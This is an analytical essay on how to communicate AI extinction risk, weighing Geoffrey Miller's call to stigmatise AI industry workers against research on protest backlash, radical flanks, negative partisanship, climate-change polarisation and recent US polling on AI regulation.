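A warning about AI is usually also an accusation, because the danger comes from something that companies choose to build. Soares wants speakers to be plain about the danger without being rude. In a reply to *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote that courage also means passing moral judgement. He wants people to ostracise those who lead, fund, staff and defend the AI industry, and to call them evil.

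### Miller's case for moral stigma

Miller argues that people morally judge other people, and not only acts or impersonal forces such as runaway competition. He also thinks a threat seems unreal if nobody is blamed for it. When someone endangers a child, the parents denounce that person and rally others against them. Miller expects listeners to decide that a speaker doesn't mean it if the speaker says companies are risking the lives of everybody's children, but won't say that the people doing it are wrong and deserve punishment. He suspects that many of his readers hold back because AI researchers are their friends, housemates or old classmates. He would shame the researchers, but then offer them a way back if they leave, tell the public what they have seen and join the campaign.

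The British trial by Social Change Lab partly supports Miller, since anger was the only emotion that predicted action. But people can be angry at a company or a decision without thinking the engineers are evil.

In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), Miller had described how stigma might slow AI, without taking a position on whether a backlash would be good. Researchers who were used to prestige would move to other well-paid work. Investors would sell their shares, and lawyers, banks and landlords would refuse to deal with the industry. Governments would find bans easier to agree on, as they did with chemical weapons after the First World War and human cloning in the 1990s. He ruled out violence, which he thought almost always makes activists lose their moral advantage.

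Investors, at least, have not been put off so far. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it warned in its paperwork that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The sale still made many people millionaires on paper, according to *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026). Miller could answer that the stigma he has in mind doesn't exist yet.

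Miller also cites historical campaigns that stigmatised slavery, experiments on live animals, chemical and biological weapons, and landmines. He says laws against such things rarely work without stigma, because police and soldiers have to believe in a ban before they will enforce it. These examples give his proposal limited support. Most were successes, so we can't tell from them how often stigma fails, and most involved practices and weapons, while Miller wants to stigmatise individuals. A commenter called Knight pointed out that campaigns against dangerous technologies had targeted companies, chief executives and politicians, and that attacking the researchers was "sort of untested".

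### Condemning people before most of the public agrees

Knight had the best argument about onlookers. If you call someone evil, you start a "moral-duel" in which onlookers must decide whether you or the person you accused is the bad one. The accused will probably lose if 90% of people already share your view, but if only 1% do, you use up credibility that you needed to win people over. Knight thought militant vegans had made this mistake, and that the risk was greater for AI because many people still think the danger sounds like science fiction.

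Miller accepted that a tiny minority can harm itself this way, but he denied that people who fear AI are one. He thinks most people are already worried and don't know how many others agree with them. Some polls from September 2026 support him. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that half of voters said AI was moving too fast, and *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported support for the bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. But only a minority in the Quinnipiac poll later that month chose a halt. Miller also needs a majority to think that the people who write the code are wicked, and someone can want a pause without thinking that.

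Another commenter argued that the comparison with vegans is flawed because calling meat production murder accuses nearly everyone who buys meat, while calling the race to superintelligence murder accuses only a small group of researchers and funders. This fits the research on moral rebels, in which people who had only watched didn't resent the person who refused, so the duel may be less risky for AI than for meat. Knight conceded the commenter's point but still worried that the public decides whether AI risk is serious by listening to leading AI scientists and even company heads, in which case advocates need some of the people they would be condemning.

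### What condemnation does to the accused

TsviBT, another commenter, was willing to call the industry's aims and some of its leaders evil, but not everyone who works in it. People rarely change their minds about their life's work all at once. An engineer might begin by doubting one project, then ask to change teams, then talk to critics, and resign a year later. If the critics have already called that engineer evil, each of these steps means siding with people who despise the engineer. Such condemnation also makes it harder for groups to negotiate.

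Miller agreed that he was polarising things, by which he meant creating a split between AI developers and everyone else, not between political parties. He said that a decade of friendly talks, and of well-meaning people joining AI companies to nudge them towards safety, had failed while pay and danger both rose. He wrote that the right time to polarise is "when we still have some moral and social leverage", because afterwards it will be too late. His argument has some force if time is short. But the failure of gentle persuasion doesn't show that condemnation would work better, and if condemnation proved to be a mistake, there would be little time to repair it.

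The word "evil" may also be inaccurate. Drake, a commenter who works on making Anthropic's models more capable, said he does so because he thinks it reduces existential risk overall, though he put the chance that this is a "horrible mistake" at about 25%. He thought most employees were somewhere between unremarkable people with a vague story about doing good and principled people trying their best. Anyone who heard them called evil and then met them would stop trusting whoever had said it. He added that people would have much less to fear if only evil people could cause a catastrophe.

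Miller called this special pleading. Tobacco kills about 8 million people a year and superintelligence could kill 8 billion, so he thought AI workers felt morally better than tobacco workers only because nobody had stigmatised them yet. Another participant, Ben, made the stronger argument that good intentions don't remove responsibility. He said that people who work hard for a company that turns out to be a scam owe something to the people it robbed. Drake then agreed that it was reasonable to accuse many employees of negligence or wilful ignorance, which left them disagreeing mainly about what kind of fault it was.

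### The Nazi comparison

One participant in the discussion also tried to stigmatise people who build AI, and one of those he was targeting responded. The group had brought up Adolf Eichmann, who helped organise the Holocaust, while trying to define an evil person. The participant cited a description of careerism in which people don't judge whether their work is moral, and hinted that it sounded familiar. He later said openly that it described many people at the leading AI companies.

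Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, replied that he was one of the people this tactic was supposed to deter and that he doubted it would work. The Holocaust had wiped out much of his extended family, and he found the comparison to it abhorrent. He said the comparison didn't make him want to talk to the people making it, whether or not they boycotted him. In an earlier, more sarcastic version of his comment, he had called being ostracised by them "a nice bonus".

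Barak said he worked on alignment because he took the risk very seriously. He also followed the forum and had ordered Yudkowsky and Soares's book in advance, so the comparison alienated an insider who was already listening to critics. He is only one person, and a colleague might have reacted with guilt instead. But his answer shows that small-scale stigma has no force against someone who would rather not deal with you anyway. Miller's 2023 essay imagined stigma on a much larger scale, with parents, spouses and landlords taking part, which would need the broad agreement that Knight thought was missing.

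The participant who had made the comparison was Jewish too, and thought it irresponsible to refuse to learn from that history. Ben didn't object to the subject, but he thought such an attack should be made openly, because a hint is hard to answer. Someone else suggested Thomas Midgley, who insisted that his leaded petrol was safe despite evidence that it wasn't. Midgley is a closer match for a person who does great harm while believing that the product is good.

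### Condemning acts, companies or leaders

Several participants supported condemnation, but not of everyone in the industry. Drake would condemn particular acts, such as a company breaking its commitments or a person taking a job that violates their stated principles. An employee can agree that a broken promise was wrong without agreeing that they are a bad person.

Knight would aim criticism at chief executives, who have more power and less public sympathy than their staff. He pointed to the suffragette Constance Lytton, who described police officers and even prison guards as good people and blamed their leaders. Blaming leaders leaves employees free to side with the critics. It also fits public opinion in the United States, where most people already distrust the heads of AI companies.

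Ben judges people's actions separately from their character. He believes that most people at the big AI companies are contributing to the worst atrocity in history, and that it would probably be reasonable for a body like the United Nations to try to prosecute them. He still wouldn't call most of them evil, because he doubts that they would do terrible things in other circumstances, and because such an accusation is hard to take back if it is false. Miller dismissed this as a gentler euphemism, but Ben's position is hardly gentle, and it shows that a speaker can avoid the word "evil" without playing down the harm.

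Jacob Coxon's resignation post is the best recent example of the narrower approach, because Coxon accused two companies and a former colleague still publicly supported the post.

### The argument against promoting enmity

The blog post *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* is about how hostile talk affects everyone who hears it. It distinguishes conflict, in which two sides may still look for an arrangement that suits both, from enmity, in which they generally don't. If people keep hearing that two groups want to destroy each other, each group is more likely to assume that the other is acting in bad faith. Both then stop looking for a deal, and one is more likely to use its power against the other. The author thinks some activists are increasing the risk of extinction this way, but doesn't try to prove it in the post.

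You can promote enmity between other people even while saying what you believe. At one end of the author's scale, a person who is asked privately whether two leaders hate each other says to ask the leaders, which doesn't promote enmity at all. At the other end, a person announces in a prominent post that one leader hates the other and wants to destroy him, which promotes it strongly. The author's real-life example is a post in which Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that the heads of AI companies would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. The author was struck that none of the top replies asked whether it was helpful to say this to a military leader.

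People who ask for less hostility are often told they are policing someone's tone. The author uses that label only for people who raise the level of threat themselves, for instance by threatening to punish the speaker. The author uses "tone moderating" for requests that threaten nobody, such as "I don't think it's helpful for the world when you promote enmity". The distinction is useful, but a speaker who hears the same gentle request from fifty people may well feel threatened.

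Commenters raised serious objections. One said that enmity is often one-sided, so a group that stays polite because it hasn't noticed it has an enemy may be worse off. Another argued that people who insist on building something likely to kill everyone "absolutely are enemies", because no compromise with them is possible. A third worried about honesty, saying that policy experts write plans that assume the heads of AI companies can work together, so they need to know if two of those heads can't stand each other.

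One reply to the second objection was that you can try to stop people without labeling them. Someone who hears "you are a murderer" may start to think of themselves as a bad person and act accordingly, and other people may give up on talking to them. The objector answered that he wasn't addressing AI researchers. He said companies would replace anyone who quit, so only force of law would help. If he is right, the public is the audience that matters. The researchers' feelings then matter less, but so does Miller's hope of driving talent out of the field.

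### The activist's dilemma

Experiments on protest give some idea of how the public might react. *The activist's dilemma* (2020), by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reports six experiments with 3,399 participants in total. Participants read about movements whose members protested in more or less extreme ways, where "extreme" meant harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. The causes included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump, and the actions included blocking highways and vandalising property.

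The more extreme the protest, the less people supported the movement. In five of the six experiments, they also supported its cause less. The best-fitting explanation was that observers thought the actions immoral, felt less emotional connection to the protesters and identified with them less. Even people who shared the protesters' politics reacted this way. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that conservatives were less supportive of anti-abortion activists who blocked a clinic entrance. The researchers also surveyed 121 activists, and all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, which they believed would win public support.

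If this holds for AI, protesters who block roads would lose sympathy even among people who fear extinction. It is less clear whether harsh words would have the same effect. Stanford's account lists "inflammatory rhetoric" among the things people tend to see as immoral, but calling an engineer evil doesn't disrupt people's lives the way blocking a road does. The same account suggests that protesters can limit the damage by explaining why their cause is urgent, and those who think AI may kill everyone can give that as their reason.

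Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that every participant in the experiments sees a protest, while in real life extreme protests reach far more people than quiet ones. Suppose a march makes each of 1 million viewers 2 points more supportive, and a blockade makes each of 10 million viewers half a point more supportive. The blockade then raises total support more. But if it makes each viewer half a point less supportive, its larger audience increases the total loss. Ozden's objection therefore holds only if an extreme protest raises support compared with no protest.

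Evidence from Britain suggests that disruptive environmental protests don't always reduce public support for their cause. Vandeweerdt, in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, describes an experiment that showed people real news articles about such protests, chosen at random but with widely read articles more likely to appear. In the preliminary results, the effects on public attitudes were mainly positive. Social Change Lab's *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* reports three surveys of about 2,000 people each, taken before, during and after most of a wave of protests. Support for climate policy didn't fall, but the surveys had no control group.

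### Whether radicals help moderates

A group can also lose support while helping others in its movement. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this with 1,116 people reading about animal rights and 1,656 reading about the climate. Everyone first read about a group with either a moderate or a radical agenda and either peaceful or radical tactics. In the climate experiment, the radical tactics were damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones and bottles at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

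| Rating of the moderate group | After a group with peaceful tactics | After a group with radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Support, animal rights (1 to 7) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Support, climate (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Identification, climate (100-point scale) | 53.8 | 59.0 |
| Willingness to act, climate (100-point scale) | 48.9 | 53.1 |

The moderates seemed more reasonable by contrast, but support for them rose by only about 0.14 standard deviations in each experiment, and the radicals lost support. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group that used them by 0.95 points, about four times what the moderates gained. A radical agenda reduced support for the radical group even more and did little for the moderates. Republicans and Democrats responded in much the same way.

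Unlike in most of the earlier experiments, support for the wider cause didn't fall. Reading about a moderate group may have let people back the cause without backing the radicals, but neither study tested this.

If the results carry over to AI, activists who block a company's doors could make a group that lobbies for safety tests look sensible, but activists who only make more extreme demands probably wouldn't. Denouncing engineers, which is Miller's approach, is neither a demand nor a physical act, so the experiments don't show whether it would help moderates. Simpson and colleagues also warn that participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which favours contrast, and that opponents could cancel the benefit by persuading the public that the groups are the same. David Sacks's phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" encourages people to see them that way. A moderate group that wants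 the benefit therefore has good reason to make clear that it is separate.

### Protests against AI companies in 2025 and 2026

Protests against AI companies have become more disruptive. In 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of the group Stop AI, held a 30-day hunger strike against Anthropic, while others protested at Google DeepMind. Reichstadter wrote of a "malignant conspiracy" against the human race. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reports that several news outlets covered the strikes but neither company responded. In August 2026, police removed about 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours (Wilkins, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, 2026). On the day of Anthropic's share sale, more than 100 people demonstrated outside its headquarters, and police arrested at least four, including Reichstadter, for blocking the doors.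 KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reports a protest in New York on the same day.

None of these reports measures what the public thought. The blockades mostly inconvenienced people who work for AI companies, so they may annoy the public less than a blocked highway would. Supporters of disruption hope for something like Extinction Rebellion's 2019 London protests, which were far larger than AI protests have been. Waging Nonviolence (2025) credits those protests with getting the British Parliament to adopt the language of a "climate emergency".

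Hunger strikes harm nobody except the striker, so Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff's results give little reason to expect a loss of public support. Strikers also answer Miller's complaint that people who fear extinction don't behave as if they mean it. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, sees a similar gap between the urgency of AI safety advocates and their openness to drastic measures. Pho's article appeared on the tenth day of 22-year-old Elliot Callender's hunger strike outside Anthropic. But a striker can be seriously hurt without persuading anyone. A critic commenting on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* argued that such protests mostly reach people who already agree, and that praising them encourages others to harm themselves for the same attention. Another commenter thought effective altruists were too quick to call hunger strikes useless.

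## What research on negative partisanship shows

Geoffrey Miller wanted to turn the public against AI developers. In the United States, such a campaign could easily turn Democrats and Republicans against each other too, without his intending it. Many voters judge a proposal partly by who supports it, and they have come to dislike the other party much more than they did in 1980.

### Voting against the other side

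In 2012, 63% of American voters said they identified with one of the two main parties, the lowest share since the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, began asking in 1952. Yet 91% of people who identified with a party or leaned towards one voted for its presidential candidate, which equalled the record. In *The rise of negative partisanship and the nationalization of U.S. elections*, Abramowitz and Webster (2016) attribute this to negative partisanship. In a two-party system, someone who can't stand one party has only the other to vote for, whether or not they like it.

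Researchers usually measure these feelings with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate a party from 0 degrees (most negative) to 100 (most positive), with 50 as neutral. Between 1980 and 2012, voters' average rating of their own party hardly changed, from 72 to 70, but their average rating of the other party fell from 45 to 30. The share who rated the other party at 30 degrees or less rose from 27% to 56%.

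The ratings also predict how people vote. Abramowitz and Webster counted voters as loyal if they chose their own party's candidates for president, House and Senate in the same election. In their analysis of the 2008 and 2012 elections, when no sitting member of Congress was on the ballot, a voter who gave the other party 0 degrees had an estimated 94% chance of being loyal, compared with 65% for a voter who gave it 50 degrees. Warmth towards one's own party also predicted loyalty, but less strongly.

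People might choose a candidate for other reasons and then come to dislike the party they rejected. To test this, Abramowitz and Webster used a survey that interviewed the same people before and after the 2012 election. Those who rated the other party lower beforehand were more likely to vote for their own party's candidate, even after accounting for how they had said they would vote. But more than 98% voted as they had said they would, so the test depends on at most about 65 of roughly 3,300 people.

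This loyalty affects what politicians can gain from taking up an issue. In the 1970s, the correlation between a district's presidential vote and its House vote averaged 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect match. By 2012–2014 it was 0.94. A representative who champions AI safety will therefore probably gain few extra votes from the other party's supporters, even if they fear AI.

### Dislike of the other party or of politics

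Fiorina (2024), a political scientist at the Hoover Institution, doubts that people always mean their thermometer ratings. He compares them to sports fans, who might give a rival team's supporters a zero yet stay friends with one of them. Survey answers have no consequences for the people who give them, so a cold rating can be a way of cheering for their own side.

Another common measure is how people say they would feel if their child married a supporter of the other party. Klar, Krupnikov and Ryan (2018), in *Affective Polarization or Partisan Disdain?*, suspected that many people object because they dread political arguments at dinner. In 2016, they ran two surveys of just over 2,000 Americans each. Some participants learned only which party the future in-law supported, while others also learned whether the person talked about politics often or rarely.

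People were unhappier about an in-law from the other party if that person often talked about politics. Only about 20% were polarised, meaning that they were happy about an in-law from their own party and unhappy about one from the other. Strong partisans were more likely to feel this way. Klar and colleagues conclude that surveys have exaggerated how much ordinary Americans dislike the other side, and that part of the dislike these surveys measure is dislike of politics.

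One result fits that explanation less well. People who learned nothing about the in-law's habits were about as unhappy as those who heard that the in-law rarely discussed politics, so they apparently weren't picturing someone who would talk about it constantly. However, Klar and colleagues asked no political questions beforehand, and surveys that ask such questions first may put people in a more partisan frame of mind.

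If Klar and colleagues are right, some listeners will be put off by anyone who sounds political, including a campaigner from their own party. Keeping parties out of a warning about AI would help with those listeners as well as with people who hate the opposing party.

### How an issue comes to divide the parties

Voters can't recoil from a party's position until they know what it is. An issue on which both parties' supporters agree can come to divide them in five steps:

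1. The public pays more attention, so politicians have more reason to talk about it.
2. Prominent politicians take opposing sides, or only one party takes it up.
3. The media tell people who stands where.
4. Supporters adopt their own leaders' position.
5. People who dislike those leaders move the other way.

The last two steps both widen the gap between the parties, but they have different implications for an advocate. A Democrat can warn about AI without reducing Republican support if people only follow their own party's leaders, but not if they also recoil from the other party's.

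In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied AI laws that American states passed between 2019 and 2022, and surveyed 129 state legislators. They identify four things that may lead politicians to take sides on a new subject: how people define the problem, what remedy they propose, who speaks for it, and which existing area of policy it falls into. A bill about AI in policing, for example, becomes part of an old argument about crime and race. Academics can appeal to both parties, while civil rights groups or technology executives may make one party suspicious.

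Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for placing an issue in whichever policy area has the friendliest politics. They found that it helped early AI bills win support from both parties. But their survey had a response rate of about 2%. They also studied only bills that passed, so we can't tell how often the approach failed.

Dias and Lelkes (2022), in *The Nature of Affective Polarization*, argue that once everyone knows where the parties stand on an issue, a person's view on it signals their party identity. If everyone knew where the parties stood on AI, people who said they feared extinction from it would also be telling strangers how they probably voted, and some would stop listening.

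### Climate change as a worked case

*A Cooling Climate for Change?* (Guber, 2013) reports that in 1998, 46% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans told Gallup that global warming had already begun. By 2008, the figures were 76% and 41%, so the gap had grown from 1 point to 35. If the parties had been equal in size, their combined average would still have risen by 12 points, and a campaigner who looked only at the total could have missed the growing division.

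Guber found that Americans divided along party lines over global warming only as they learned about the subject and about what their leaders thought of it. The share who told Gallup they didn't understand global warming at all fell from 22% in 1992 to 3% in 2010, so ignorance doesn't explain the split. *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) found a similar pattern in ten Gallup polls. Among Democrats, concern rose with education and with how well people said they understood the issue, while among Republicans these links were weaker or reversed.

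The most famous messenger was a partisan one. Al Gore had been a Democratic vice-president and presidential candidate before he made the film *An Inconvenient Truth*. In 2007 the film won an Academy Award, and Gore shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the United Nations' climate panel. By the following year, public concern had reached levels not seen since the late 1990s, according to Dunlap and colleagues (2016), in *Partisan Polarization Widens in the U.S.*

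Guber cites Pew figures showing that the share of Americans who saw solid evidence of warming fell from 77% to 59% between the film's release and 2010, mainly because Republicans became more sceptical. She finds it "tempting to suggest" that activists like Gore not only drew attention to the danger but also emboldened their opponents. She is right to be tentative, because a deep recession and the leak of climate researchers' emails happened in the same period.

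Merkley and Stecula (2020) tested this idea more directly in *Party Cues in the News*. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism, then used software to track what politicians from each party said in the news. Scepticism, including among Republicans, was linked to party leaders' messages, especially those from Democrats. According to Big Think, Democratic messages in favour of climate science increased before Republican scepticism did, while changes in opinion didn't predict changes in the messages.

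This order of events makes it unlikely that Democrats were simply responding to growing doubt. But something else could have caused both. A climate bill, for instance, might prompt Democrats to give speeches and fossil fuel companies to campaign against it. Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans, who read about the scientific consensus together with a cue from a Democrat or a Republican. The results supported the view that such cues can make some people more sceptical.

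Many activists and researchers instead blame a misinformation campaign by industry and its conservative allies. In *Debate*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, Merkley and Stecula reply that there is "relatively little evidence" that this campaign directly reached or influenced the public. Another essay from the institute argues that Republicans heard about the danger overwhelmingly from politicians they opposed. Both accounts could be partly right. Industry could have influenced Republican politicians, who then influenced their voters, even if the campaign never reached most of those voters directly.

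In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, Tesler (2017) compared conservatives' doubts about climate change and evolution, two subjects on which scientists agree. Conservatives who followed the news more closely were more likely to doubt climate change, but following the news made no difference to their doubts about evolution. This suggests that political messages, rather than a general distrust of science, caused much of the doubt about climate change, though it doesn't show whether conservatives were following their own leaders or reacting against Democrats.

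The media's role is less certain. The econometrician Jan Magnus helped build a model of American climate opinion in which social pressure mattered much more than news coverage. In the model, concern in Democratic counties would even rise very slightly if Republicans controlled all the media. People may learn their side's position more from friends and neighbours than from television.

*AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a forum post written after Microsoft's Bing chatbot alarmed some of its users, uses Guber's findings as a warning to people who fear AI. It argues that public opinion on AI has not yet settled along tribal lines, and that advocates should use this time to persuade people with honesty, humility and empathy. The post attributes the split over climate change mainly to people's tendency to believe what wins approval from those around them, and warns that overconfident speakers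 make the problem worse.

A polite, humble tone may not be enough, though. If Merkley and Stecula are right, a large part of the problem was that Gore was a Democrat, which a humbler tone would not have changed.

### Following leaders and recoiling from opponents

Researchers can test whether people are following their own party's leader or recoiling from the other party's by keeping a policy the same and changing who supports it. During the 2008 presidential campaign, Nicholson (2012, *Polarizing Cues*) asked Americans about immigration reform and housing foreclosures. He randomly told some of them that Barack Obama supported the policy and others that John McCain did, while a control group heard about neither candidate. The candidates actually agreed on both policies, so Nicholson didn't have to invent a position for either.

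Republicans became more opposed to a policy when they heard that Obama supported it, and Democrats became more opposed when they heard that McCain did. Neither man's support won over his own party. A further experiment with President George W. Bush had the same result. Politicians' names had this effect, but party labels apparently did not. In a 2014 summary for the American Journal of Political Science, Nicholson concludes that presidents are likely to meet opposition simply because of their party.

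Donald Trump gave researchers an unusual chance to test whether people follow their own leader, because he had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2018) told people about either his liberal or his conservative position. Unlike Nicholson, they found that people often followed their leader. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, and self-described conservatives were among the most likely to move toward his position, even when it was liberal.

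People who knew little about politics were also especially likely to follow Trump. That seems to conflict with the climate research, in which better-informed people were more divided. The likely reason is that everyone in an experiment learns the leader's position. In everyday life, people who follow the news learn it too, but those who ignore politics often don't.

The same researchers later repeated the experiment with 978 people and 20 issues, in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* (Barber and Pope, 2023). Several weeks beforehand, they asked participants how much they cared about each issue. They scored support for the liberal position as 1, opposition as −1 and "don't know" as 0. The table shows how much a cue from Trump changed Republicans' average answer.

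| Trump's stated position | Republicans who cared "not at all" | Republicans who cared "very much" |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | +0.32 | +0.22 |
| Conservative | −0.06 | −0.18 |

Republicans who cared about an issue were harder to move in a liberal direction and easier to move in a conservative one. The estimates for the two groups are uncertain and their margins of error overlap, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures.

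This makes it risky for advocates to raise people's concern about AI. If Republicans come to see AI regulation as a liberal policy, earlier efforts to make them care more about AI might leave them less willing to follow a Republican president who supports regulation and more willing to follow one who attacks it.

In Barber and Pope's later experiment, the average answer across all participants, Democrats included, still moved in Trump's direction. Any movement away from him among Democrats was therefore too small to cancel the movement toward him among others. There is better evidence that people adopt their own leaders' positions than that they move away from those of opposing leaders.

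### Whether arguments still work

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested whether people follow their leaders blindly. If they do, an argument should become much less persuasive once they know that their leader disagrees with it. The experiment included more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for Trump or Joe Biden in 2020. It used 48 messages on 24 issues, and each person gave opinions on five issues.

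Before each question, participants saw their leader's position, a message arguing against that position, both or neither. One message cited a Senate report to argue that torturing suspected terrorists produces little useful information. Some of the Trump voters who read it also learned that Trump had endorsed waterboarding.

People moved towards their leader's position when they learned it, and towards the message's argument when they read it. The message had about the same effect whether or not they knew that their leader disagreed. Rand and Tappin explain in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?* that people treated the leader's position and the argument as separate pieces of evidence and combined them.

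A leader's opposition can outweigh an argument without making the argument less persuasive. Suppose a message raises support for a law by 3 points on its own, and a leader's opposition lowers it by 5. If the two effects simply add, people who hear both will be 2 points less supportive than people who hear neither. The argument is still worth making, because without it they would be 5 points less supportive.

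Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, independently repeated the analysis and got the same results, which also held up under several extra checks. An error in the calculations is therefore unlikely, but an experiment with new participants and messages would be a harder test. MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023) notes that other arguments might have produced different results. Participants also saw their leader's position without the talking points that partisan media would usually supply.

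The experiment didn't test how people respond when a disliked politician makes the argument. The leader was always from the participant's own party, and the opposing message didn't come from a rival leader. A Republican might weigh an argument about AI fairly when it isn't attributed to anyone, but dismiss the same words from a Democratic senator. What happened with Gore is closer to the second case, so Tappin and colleagues' result doesn't contradict Merkley and Stecula's.

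### What this means for a warning about AI

The messenger may well matter more than the wording. Barber and Pope's scale has a standard deviation of at most 1, so the shift of 0.32 among Republicans who didn't care about an issue was at least 0.32 standard deviations. In the organ donation experiment, threatening language raised people's sense of pressure by only 0.13. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured different things, but it suggests that advocates who work hard on the wording of a message should also think hard about which politician will deliver it.

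The climate case suggests that the first famous messengers may matter most, because they can teach people which party to associate with an issue. This is a plausible guess, since none of these experiments varied the order in which people heard from each party. It still gives advocates a reason to look for supporters in both parties before holding a large public event with supporters from only one.

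Praise from an opponent can also hurt a proposal. If a famous Democrat called a Republican senator's AI safety bill excellent, Nicholson's results suggest that some Republicans would like the bill less, and the praise might not even win over many Democrats. It would be safer for the Democrat to help privately.

A partisan messenger can raise support for a law and still make it less likely to pass. In a hypothetical country with two equally large parties, A and B, 52% of each party's voters support an AI safety law. A well-known politician from party A gives a speech that raises support by 6 points in A and lowers it by 4 in B. The table compares the politician with an independent messenger who raises support by 1 point in each party.

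| Messenger | Support in A | Support in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Politician from A | 58% | 48% | 53% |
| Independent | 53% | 53% | 53% |

Both messengers raise average support by 1 point, since (6 − 4) ÷ 2 = 1. A national poll would show no difference between them, so an advocate would need to ask pollsters for results by party to see one. If the law needs votes from both parties, and B's legislators support it only when most of their own voters do, the politician's speech has prevented it from passing.

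Party A's politician might still be the right choice if A can pass the law alone, because the speech would strengthen support within the party that has the votes. The drawback would come later, if B won power and its voters wanted the law repealed.

The best messenger may be someone whose support is unexpected. *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues (2023)* describes a large trial of this idea with COVID-19 vaccines. In October 2021, the researchers spent $100,000 on YouTube advertisements that showed Trump talking about the vaccine in Fox News interviews. They estimated that the advertisements led to 103 extra vaccinations in the average county that received them, or about 104,000 in total, at roughly a dollar each.

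That would be very cheap, but the evidence is weak, because chance alone would produce an increase at least this large about one time in ten. The trial does have the rare strength of measuring actual vaccinations instead of answers to a pollster. A comparable trial on AI might show Republicans a clip of a Republican who fears superintelligence, then count how many contact their representative.

### How far the findings apply

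Nearly all of this research comes from the United States, where a voter who rejects one main party has little choice but the other. In countries with more parties, people who dislike one can choose among several others. Negative partisanship exists there too. Abramowitz and Webster cite a Canadian study in which people who disliked a party were more likely to vote and to take part in activities such as protest rallies. But a British or German advocate can't assume that a politician's support for AI safety would split voters in the same way.

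The experiments are also short. Most participants read a sentence about a politician's position and answered a question soon afterwards, with nothing at stake. Climate opinion divided over a decade in which people repeatedly heard the same cues from politicians, the media and each other. A survey that presents one cue could underestimate the effect of this repetition, and could also overestimate the effect of a single speech, since most voters would never hear about it.

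The party cues in this research mostly came from presidents and presidential candidates, whom people already loved or hated. Many of the best-known warnings about AI have come from scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, whose party affiliations most listeners probably couldn't name. Their warnings may therefore start with no party cue, but can acquire one as soon as a politician quotes them.

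## Whether AI danger is becoming a party issue in the United States

By late 2026, politicians in both American parties had taken public positions on AI. As a result, many voters were learning about the danger at the same time as they learned who believed in it. Democrats had become more worried than Republicans, and the two parties' supporters disagreed about whom to trust, but they still wanted many of the same rules.

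### Worry, regulation, trust and AI companies

The gap between the parties on AI varies a lot with what pollsters ask, such as how much AI worries people, whether they want more regulation, whether they trust the government to regulate, or what they think of AI companies.

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats, but Democrats are now more worried. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that in June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. The Republican share had fallen by 9 points since 2023, while the Democratic share had risen from 31% in 2021 and 46% in 2023. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative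 effect on the country. In a YouGov poll that asked about any technology, not just AI, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that it could end the human race.

The size of the party gap on regulation depends on the wording of the question. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. The centre calls this a bipartisan demand, and majorities of both parties did agree, but they were 24 points apart. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), a July survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted AI strictly regulated, a gap of only 5 points. The Annenberg question asked people to judge the record of Donald Trump's government,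 and a Republican who wants strict rules may not want to say that Trump has failed to provide them. The two surveys also recruited people differently, which could explain some of the difference.

Other polls about specific measures resemble the Rutgers result. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, called party differences in its June 2026 poll "negligible". *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports strong support from both parties for a federal AI agency.

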